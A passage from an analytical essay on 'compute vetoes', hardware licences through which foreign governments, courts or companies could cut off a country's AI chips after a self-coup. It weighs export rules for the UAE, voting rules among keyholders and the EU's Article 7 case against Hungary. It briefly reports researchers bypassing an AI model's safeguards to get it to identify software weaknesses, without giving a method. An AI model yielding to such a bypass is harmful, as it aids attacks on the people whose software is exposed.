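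The rule's opponents in Congress also said little about repression. After the 2025 agreements, Democratic senators complained that there were too few safeguards against diversion to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE Saudis* (2025). An August 2026 House letter (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026) objected that the Commerce Department had offered no evidence that the risks of diversion and weapons proliferation had fallen. In a letter that month (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a Politico report that government staff had warned of major security risks.

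Some of the same politicians do care about Emirati conduct. Sudan Tribune (2026) reports that Warren and other senators wrote to the State Department about evidence that the UAE was helping the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting in Sudan's civil war. The UAE denies arming the group. The senators asked for a plan to prevent further violence around the city of El Obeid, but they did not send the request to the department that controls chip exports.

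Warren also objected to the rule because of the president's finances. In a July statement (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she said that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. According to Just Security, these ties may have helped the UAE, while the White House has denied any conflict of interest. Whatever the truth in this case, *L*, the cooperation lost by refusing, includes only the loss to the keyholder's country. The person who decides whether to sign may also lose something personally by refusing, and a rich host government can easily arrange this.

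### Did Washington give up control?

Just Security argues that the administration gave away control over compute, which may be one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets in the years ahead, and asked for very little in return. G42 can now buy millions of chips without the earlier security conditions. The limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centres were part of the export licences, so they ended with the licences.

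Some lawyers who advise exporters describe a smaller change than press coverage suggested. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) says the coverage made military goods and AI chips sound licence-free for the whole country, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to approve each recipient by name. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) also says that chips for anyone not on the approved list still need a licence. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), however, predicts potentially significant quantities of additional exports without a licence.

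The lawyers are right about the rule, but they are advising clients on whether they may ship to a particular customer. The list of recipients who can get chips without a licence includes the Emirati government, the army and the country's leading AI company, which are the recipients that matter in a power grab. Limiting licence-free chips to that list may keep them from a Chinese front company, but it does almost nothing to restrain an Emirati ruler.

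Washington still has some control. The bureau could take names off the list, and Just Security notes that the decision may not survive a change of leadership in Washington. American companies are also due to run data centres on the Abu Dhabi campus. The US government could order them to stop serving an Emirati agency, as Microsoft stopped serving Unit 8200, although in this case Emirati soldiers could reach the machines.

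The larger change is that chips now go to G42 unless somebody in Washington decides to stop them. Before July, G42 got no chips if officials left its application unanswered, so the UAE had to keep asking. An American official who had doubts about a friendly ruler could once have held up the chips by working slowly, but would now have to propose a public measure against a Major Defense Partner.

Other countries will probably want the same terms. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template for the Gulf and other strategic partners, and Just Security doubts that Washington can favour the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel for long. Each concession to one friendly government makes it harder to impose conditions on the next, which could also be a problem for any veto negotiated country by country.

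### Where American law considers human rights

American export law contains a human-rights test that, on paper, covers AI chips. The test first applied to police equipment. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Crime control and detection* regulation, officials generally look favourably on an application unless there is "civil disorder" in the country or a risk that the buyer will use the goods to abuse human rights. In October 2020 the Bureau's *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020) extended the test to everything else that needs a licence, except goods that the government controls because they are in short supply. ArentFox Schiff's *Human Rights Now Part of US Export Licensing Review* (2020) warned exporters not to overlook the extension, since the rule's title mentions only crime control. A reprint by CustomsMobile shows that the wording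 was still in place in February 2026.

Officials who considered the Gulf applications in 2025 should therefore have asked whether the buyers could use the chips specifically to violate human rights. They may have, but the public statement on the approvals mentions security and reporting and does not mention human rights.

The test applies only to licence applications. The July rule ended applications for the approved Emirati recipients, which also ended the human-rights review of their chips. This was probably a side effect, but the bureau does not seem to have been very worried about it, because the same rule lets Emirati agencies receive some goods controlled for crime-control reasons without individual licences, subject to other restrictions.

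Most democracies faced no such review. The bureau enforces its licence requirement for the most advanced chips only for certain groups of countries that it considers risky, and for companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. A German or South Korean company can buy the chips without applying for a licence. If President Yoon's martial law had succeeded, American officials would have had no South Korean chip application to refuse. They would first have had to impose a new licence requirement on a treaty ally.

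The test would also cover some self-coups better than others. Tanks and mass protests would presumably count as civil disorder, but a postponed election that the public accepted would not. It is also hard to say that a leader has used a chip "specifically" to postpone an election. The test would be least likely to cover a leader who met little resistance at home, although that is when foreign pressure would be most needed.

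The United States can also act over human rights without waiting for a license application, by adding a buyer to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Steptoe's *New Human Rights Licensing Policy Under US Export Controls* cites the bureau's October 2019 blacklisting of Chinese surveillance and AI companies, including SenseTime and Megvii, over the repression of Uyghurs. Those companies were from a rival country, but the bureau later blacklisted NSO, which was not. The approvals in the July rule do not override the blacklist, so the bureau could still blacklist an Emirati agency.

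### How the United States withdrew two AI models

In June 2026 the US government showed how fast it can cut off foreign users. Anthropic, an American AI company, had released two models on 9 June. Mythos 5 was for a few trusted partners working on cyber defence, and Fable 5 was a version with stronger safeguards for everyone else. On 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

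The government was worried about cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the legal grounds, which included the risk that the models would help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same weaknesses. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official told Fox Business the company's response had damaged the government's trust.

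On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government computing power for research and early access to important new models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, attributed the withdrawal to a new assessment of "diversion risks" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026) and said officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reports.

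Many Europeans saw the order as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for their AI, as Nolan (2026) describes in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The law professor Théodore Christakis (2026) disagrees. In *The Anthropic episode*, he points out that Americans lost the models too and that officials had reportedly first asked for a voluntary withdrawal covering everyone. He thinks they singled out foreigners because export control, which works by nationality, was the quickest legal tool available. He is probably right that Europe was not the target. But he also notes that one government had removed the models from the whole world, reportedly after a ninety-minute ultimatum and without consulting its allies.

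The American government took 76 days to apply its coup law to Niger, but it stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 three days after its release. So a compute veto need not fail because officials are slow. In June they acted on disputed evidence and accepted major disruption to friendly countries because they thought American security was at risk. The cutoff did not depend on anyone in those countries seizing power, and no promise about democracy from their governments would have restored access.

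The order also suggests that a lack of legal power may not restrain officials for long. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and had said in published opinions that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order. A similar letter to a chip company might stop deliveries to a usurper within a day, even in a country that had never needed a licence. It would not stop chips already in the country, but it might cut off American models the usurper was using over the internet.

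Bove reports that Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the Defense Department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A company that held a key might therefore be willing to set conditions that no government has put in its chip deals. It would also need to withstand its home government's displeasure, which could hurt Anthropic because it relied on federal contracts and was preparing to go public.

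### Chinese and European terms

China has published nothing comparable to the American terms for the Gulf, and it has exported far fewer advanced AI chips. Its 2020 Export Control Law requires officials to consider national security, international obligations, the destination, the buyer and the intended use, but not human rights. A Chinese supplier might well attach political conditions to a large sale, but they would more likely concern Taiwan than the buyer's term limits, because China usually says it opposes interference in other countries' internal affairs.

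The European Union has come closer to making repression a reason to restrict exports. Its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, lets authorities require a licence for surveillance technology that is not on any control list if the buyer may intend it for "internal repression" or serious human-rights violations. Industry had strongly resisted earlier international controls on surveillance tools, and Steptoe notes that the United States was slow to implement them.

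The regulation covers surveillance tools and does not provide for stopping exports of general-purpose AI chips after a self-coup. European companies also make few advanced AI chips that their governments could withhold. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, but blocking exports of those machines would affect only future chips.

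## Can the choice of keyholders and voting rule make a veto more reliable?

No chip exporter has promised to cut off a friendly government that seizes power. A compute veto might still work if several governments held keys and only a few had to refuse for the compute to stop. But the fewer refusals the voting rule requires, the more easily keyholders could also shut down the chips when there is no power grab.

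### Five keyholders who decide separately

Suppose five governments hold keys to a country's chips. During a power grab, each has a 20% chance of refusing to renew the operating licence. In an ordinary renewal period, each has a 5% chance of refusing for reasons of its own, such as a trade dispute or a deadlocked cabinet. These percentages are invented. Suppose also that one government's refusal doesn't make another's more likely.

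If one refusal is enough to stop the chips, they keep running only when all five keyholders sign. During a power grab the chance of that is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chips stop in 67% of cases. If three must refuse, there are ten ways to pick three refusers from five, so the chance that exactly three refuse is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.1%. Adding the chances that four or five refuse, the chips stop in 5.8% of cases.

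| Refusals needed to stop the chips | Signatures needed to keep them running | Chance of a stop in a power grab | Chance of a stop in an ordinary period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 2 | 4 | 26% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.03% | 0.00003% |

The one-refusal rule would stop most power grabs, but it would make the compute too unreliable for any country's hospitals to depend on. With four renewals a year, a country would have a 64% chance of losing its compute at least once in an ordinary year. If a power grab happened in one renewal period out of 100, only about 3% of shutoffs would come during a power grab, and the rest would be false alarms. Under the three-refusal rule, about a third of shutoffs would come during a power grab, but 94% of power grabs would go ahead with the chips running.

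A majority rule does worse here than a single keyholder acting alone, who would refuse 20% of the time. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority of independent voters is more reliable than one voter if each is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is usually wrong. If each keyholder had a 60% chance of refusing, at least three would refuse in 68% of power grabs. A majority rule therefore makes the veto more reliable when keyholders are inclined to refuse, but it makes the veto less reliable when they are reluctant, unless the rule is changed so that one or two refusals are enough.

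### When the keyholders follow one backer

Five allied governments might not decide independently. If they all depend on the same backer for arms or chips, and all do what it does, their votes will always match, so the chance of a stop is 20% in a power grab and 5% in an ordinary period under any voting rule.

That is much worse than 67%, but it is more than three times the 5.8% for five independent governments when three must refuse. A strict rule needs several governments to act at once, and one government that the others follow can get them to do so. But the host's constitution then depends on that one foreign government's opinion of the host's leader.

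A backer can control the veto without controlling every key. If three of the five keyholders follow it and three refusals are required, the other two can't stop the chips by themselves, so the chance of a shutoff is again 20%. Aarne and Petrie expect something similar within a single country, because a state that split its votes among several independent representatives would have an incentive to make them vote as a bloc.

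Pressure can also make keyholders less independent, as British pressure on Germany did when Germany held up the sale of Eurofighters to Turkey. Designers comparing schemes should count the governments that can resist such pressure, which may be far fewer than the number of keys.

### When one friend's signature is enough

The bottom row of the table shows Aarne and Petrie's proposal that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough. This protects very well against abuse. With five keyholders, an unjustified stop would happen in about one ordinary period in three million. But a justified stop would happen in only about one power grab in 3,000, and never if the leader had one friend among the keyholders who was certain to sign.

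They had good reasons to worry about abuse. If every signature were needed, a keyholder could demand excessive concessions by threatening to let everyone's chips lock. The threat would be especially dangerous from a state that had secretly found a way round the lock on its own chips, since it could disable everyone else's and keep computing. With only three major blocs, a majority rule would not solve this, because any two could gang up on the third.

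They suggest the opposite rule for new restrictions on chips, requiring every approving state to sign, so any one of them can block a change. Both choices favour leaving chips running. This suits a system meant to reassure suspicious great powers, but it would also help a leader who already had enough compute to seize power.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a voting system in which a majority or supermajority could impose new rules on everyone. They think major states would mostly insist on having enough votes to block such rules, because the rest could otherwise collude, for example by throttling the type of chip that one country relied on until it shared its technology. But they think states might still accept such a system as a check on concentrated power if they were unsure which of them would be outvoted.

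That uncertainty may be hard to find. The United States leads in advanced chips and AI models, so it can guess that it would be the target. A small country that imports its chips has more reason to accept the risk, but a power grab there would threaten the rest of the world much less. If Aarne and Petrie are right about what major states would negotiate, a supermajority rule would bind every country except those where a power grab would be most dangerous to the rest of the world.

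### How Hungary's friends defeated a unanimity rule

The European Union has tried a rule under which nearly all of a government's partners must agree to punish it. Under Article 7 of the EU treaty, four-fifths of the other member states can declare that a member is at clear risk of seriously breaching the Union's values, which include democracy. All the others must agree to find that a serious and persistent breach exists, and only then can they suspend the member's voting rights. For Hungary, the first step needed 21 states and the second needed every state except Hungary (Nguyen 2025, *What the EU should do about Viktor Orbán*).

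Unanimity among 26 governments is very hard to reach. Even if each government had a 90% chance of voting to punish Hungary, and all decided independently, the chance of a unanimous vote would be about 6.5%.

The European Commission opened a case against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament began one against Hungary the next year. The two governments were allies, and each could block the final step against the other. Each also had its own reasons to keep the procedure weak. Poland's ruling party lost its majority in October 2023, but Robert Fico became Slovakia's prime minister the same month and gave Hungary's leader, Viktor Orbán, a new ally.

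Painot's *The use of Article 7 as a protection tool* describes a legal argument that might have broken the pact between Poland and Hungary. Lawyers often read an ambiguous text in the way that gives it some effect, and Article 7 has no effect if two accused governments can protect each other. On that reading, neither country's vote should have counted in the other's case. A compute agreement could include the same exclusion from the start. But the exclusion would not have removed Slovakia's vote, because nobody had opened a case against Slovakia. Most keyholders in a compute scheme would probably be like Slovakia, friendly to the leader and not accused of anything.

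The EU faced other obstacles besides the unanimity rule. *The EU vs Hungary* (Pőcze, 2026) points out that the Council, where the member governments meet, could not even find the four-fifths majority for recommendations to Hungary. The Council held hearings for nearly eight years without result. For most of the 2010s, the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group, also protected Orbán because it wanted to keep his party's seats in the European Parliament. Keyholders governed by parties from the same political family might similarly protect one another, even if their countries had few other ties.

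An easier voting rule did make the same group of governments more willing to impose a penalty. In December 2022 the Council suspended some of Hungary's EU funds by qualified majority, which requires 55% of states with 65% of the population. Nguyen reports that by March 2025 the EU was withholding about €22 billion from Hungary under its various rules, or roughly 11% of the country's annual output.

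The penalty did not change Orbán's course. Pőcze says it hurt students, researchers, small firms and opposition-run cities most, while Orbán's government used the cuts as propaganda. In late 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion, in what Pőcze calls a deal with Orbán. Other EU leaders wanted his consent at the time to open membership talks with Ukraine. He gave it by taking what FIIA, a Finnish foreign policy institute, calls a "coffee break", leaving the room while they decided.

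Orbán's vetoes illustrate the danger of letting one government block a joint decision. On 23 February 2026, Hungary vetoed a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine (Khrapov 2026, *Forged by Crisis, Fractured by Design*). It had also often threatened to block sanctions on Russia, then dropped its objections in return for concessions. If a country's chips needed every keyholder's signature at each renewal, a leader like Orbán could withhold one to block the renewal or win concessions.

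In the end, Hungarian voters removed Orbán in April 2026. The EU then had to decide when to close its Article 7 case against Hungary. It had closed Poland's case within months of Donald Tusk's government taking office, although his reforms were far from complete. The EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* argues that Hungary no longer breaches the EU's values. The party of Hungary's new prime minister, Péter Magyar, belongs to that group.

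In September, Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026) reported that a final decision was expected in early 2027. On 7 December, Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reported that Socialist members were demanding further democratic reforms first. The dispute had also become part of the bargaining over the European Parliament's mid-term reshuffle. Similar partisan interests could affect how quickly keyholders restored a country's compute after cutting it off, even once the usurper had gone.

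### Rival and neutral states

As a keyholder, a rival of the host government would have no partnership to protect and good reason to fear a usurper, but it would also gain from stopping the host's compute even when there is no power grab. It could call a disputed election a self-coup, forge evidence of a plot, or secretly encourage a real plot and then refuse to sign.

A rival's refusal would therefore be weaker evidence of a power grab. Suppose it refuses in 60% of power grabs and 30% of ordinary periods. It is then twice as likely to refuse during a power grab as at other times, while the friendly governments in the first example are four times as likely. If one refusal were enough to cut off compute, the host would have to assume that the rival could do so whenever relations were bad. No leading AI power is likely to accept that, and Aarne and Petrie note that a state able to make its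 own chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing ungoverned ones.

If one keyholder's signature were enough to keep the chips running, adding a rival would create the opposite problem, because the leader would have one more government that might rescue him. A usurper who had lost all his old allies could offer to change sides, and the rival would then have to choose between punishing the power grab and gaining an ally. Russia's rescue of Lukashenko suggests that some governments would choose the ally.

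A neutral country might be fairer, and it would have less to lose. Suppose that, in the keyholder's calculation, a neutral country has a small interest in stopping the power grab (*B* = 2) and almost no partnership at stake (*L* = 1), while *C* and *N* are still 1. It should refuse if it thinks it has at least a one-in-three chance of success. The friendly partner in the original example needed a 44% chance, although it cared five times as much about the outcome.

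However, holding a key makes a neutral state worth courting. The host government could offer it investment, cheap AI services or a defence agreement, and accepting these would give it more to lose. If *L* rose to 8, the neutral state would need an 80% chance of success. It would also have fewer spies and diplomats to tell it what was happening, and its tradition of staying out of other countries' quarrels would give it a respectable excuse for signing. A treaty could ban gifts and new contracts between hosts and neutral keyholders, but stopping ordinary trade from growing would be very hard.

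### Mixing the blocs

A mixed group could use a rival's readiness to refuse without letting it act alone. If the group had one such rival and four friendly governments, and stopping the chips required the rival and at least two friends to refuse, the chips would stop in about 11% of power grabs. That is nearly double the 5.8% for a group of five friendly governments in which three must refuse. Unjustified stops would also rise, from 0.1% of ordinary periods to 0.4%.

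This is an improvement, but two friends still have to refuse, and they might be less willing to do so alongside a rival. The leader would certainly call them tools of a foreign enemy, and their own voters might agree, particularly if the rival had objected first. The rival could help most by staying quiet, but it might struggle to do so.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one keyholder, which would give them a stake in a system that great powers dominate. The bloc might include governments with no particular tie to the host. But it would need its own voting rule, and a leader could try to win over just enough members to prevent a refusal. If refusal required unanimity, a single member could block it, a problem the EU has faced with Hungary.

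The blocs would also have to trust the hardware. In one design Aarne and Petrie propose, two blocs that distrust each other build overlapping parts, every output passes through both sides' security processors, and the device locks if the processors disagree. A country outside both blocs could trust the result unless the blocs colluded. A simpler version, in which each bloc builds the control processor for the other's chips, would be unsafe because hidden flaws in the licensing system might let one bloc restrict the other's compute in unexpected ways.

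### Courts and companies

An international court could be a more reliable keyholder than a foreign government because judges have no military bases to protect and no chips to sell. If the court ruled that a leader had broken the host country's constitution, it could use its key to act on the ruling instead of relying on the leader to obey. The EU's court has no such power. It has ruled against Hungary over universities, charities, asylum and a radio station, but the rulings did not make Orbán change direction.

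But courts are slow. Hungary passed a law in 2017 that threatened the Central European University in Budapest. By the time the EU's court found it unlawful in October 2020, the university had moved most of its teaching to Vienna. Many courts issue emergency orders within days, but most judges would rightly be reluctant to cut off a country's data centres on incomplete evidence. Governments also choose international judges, and they can punish foreign judges, as the United States did to the Brazilian judge in charge of Bolsonaro's trial. They would have more reason to punish a judge who held a compute key.

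Companies can act faster, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. Aarne and Petrie think some multinationals have enough leverage to negotiate votes of their own. But three American companies would not provide three independent votes, because Washington could put the same pressure on all of them. If the US government also held a key, it might decide all four American votes in a crisis. Companies from several countries would be better, but few outside the United States and China supply enough advanced AI to have a strong claim to a key.

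### Licences that lapse unless renewed

If a licence expires unless governments renew it, failing to decide has the same effect as refusing. Suppose that in a power grab each of the five friendly governments has a 20% chance of deliberately refusing, a 30% chance of failing to decide in time, and a 50% chance of signing. If stopping the chips required three explicit orders, they would stop only 5.8% of the time. If the chips stopped when three signatures were missing, they would stop 50% of the time, even though no government was more willing to refuse.

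The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used a similar default to stop a government's friends from shielding it. If a party to the agreement complained that Iran had broken it, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to prevent that. Any permanent member could veto the resolution, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions with their own vetoes. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay it won four votes out of 15, and the sanctions returned in September.

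Russia and China weakened the restored sanctions on Iran by refusing to recognise them. A chip lock would be harder to ignore, because a locked chip needs a valid signature whatever anyone thinks of the law. But the three European governments wanted to restore sanctions on an adversary, and the default stopped Iran's friends from blocking them. A compute veto would have to work even when friends of the government it targeted held most of the keys.

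Lapsing licences also make accidental shutdowns more common. If each keyholder has a 10% chance of missing an ordinary renewal, as well as its 5% chance of refusing, three signatures will be missing in 2.7% of ordinary periods. With four renewals a year, the host would have about a 10% chance of an unjustified shutdown each year. That would be a strong reason to automate the signing, but then the chips would once again keep running if the keyholders couldn't decide.

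Letting any one keyholder extend an expired licence would prevent such accidents, but it would also let one sympathetic keyholder keep a usurper's licence in force. As a compromise, any one keyholder could grant a single one-week extension, after which three would have to sign any further extension. This would cover a missed deadline or a broken connection, but it would also give a usurper an extra week, and some self-coups have succeeded or failed in less time.

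### Triggers agreed in advance

Keyholders could agree beforehand on which acts would make them refuse to sign, such as soldiers preventing the legislature from meeting for seven days. The agreement would make it easier for each government to refuse, because the others would have promised to do the same and none would have to go first. If the agreement raised each keyholder's chance of refusing from 20% to 60%, the chance of three refusals would rise from 5.8% to 68%. None of the changes to the voting rule raises that chance nearly as much without also making false alarms common.

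The chips could not tell whether the trigger had been met, so somebody would have to certify that soldiers had closed a legislature. If each keyholder decided this for itself, it could avoid its promise as easily as the State Department has avoided Section 7008, the American coup law. An independent panel could decide instead, by a majority of members from countries without large contracts in the host country, though the leader would then try to influence it.

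With a precise trigger, a leader also knows what to avoid. A leader who knew the seven-day rule could leave the legislature open, postpone the election and get a friendly court to approve. A vague trigger, such as "a serious breach of the constitution", would cover this but would bring back the arguments about what counts. The leader's opponents might also set off a precise trigger on purpose. If the rule depended only on whether the legislature had met, an opposition majority could stay away for a week to shut down the government's compute.

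The host's own legislature could hold one of the required keys. If a president closed the legislature, it would stop signing, and no one abroad would have to judge the president's actions. This would have worked better in Peru in 1992, when the president closed Congress, than in El Salvador in 2025, when the assembly was on the president's side and would have signed. But a president willing to send soldiers into a legislature could also send them to take the key, or appoint a new assembly and demand that the other keyholders recognise it.

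Even if the trigger worked perfectly, the keyholders could still break their promise and sign. One technical fix might be to keep each state's private key inside a guarantee processor that controls what the key can sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest this to stop a state from secretly approving two conflicting files, but the processor could also block signatures on a host's licence once the panel had certified a power grab.

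The panel would then hold the real veto. Ministers could no longer trade their approval for a military base or an air route, or exempt an ally at war from a cutoff, as France would have wanted to do in Chad. A government would have to give up this discretion before it knew which of its friends the panel would condemn.
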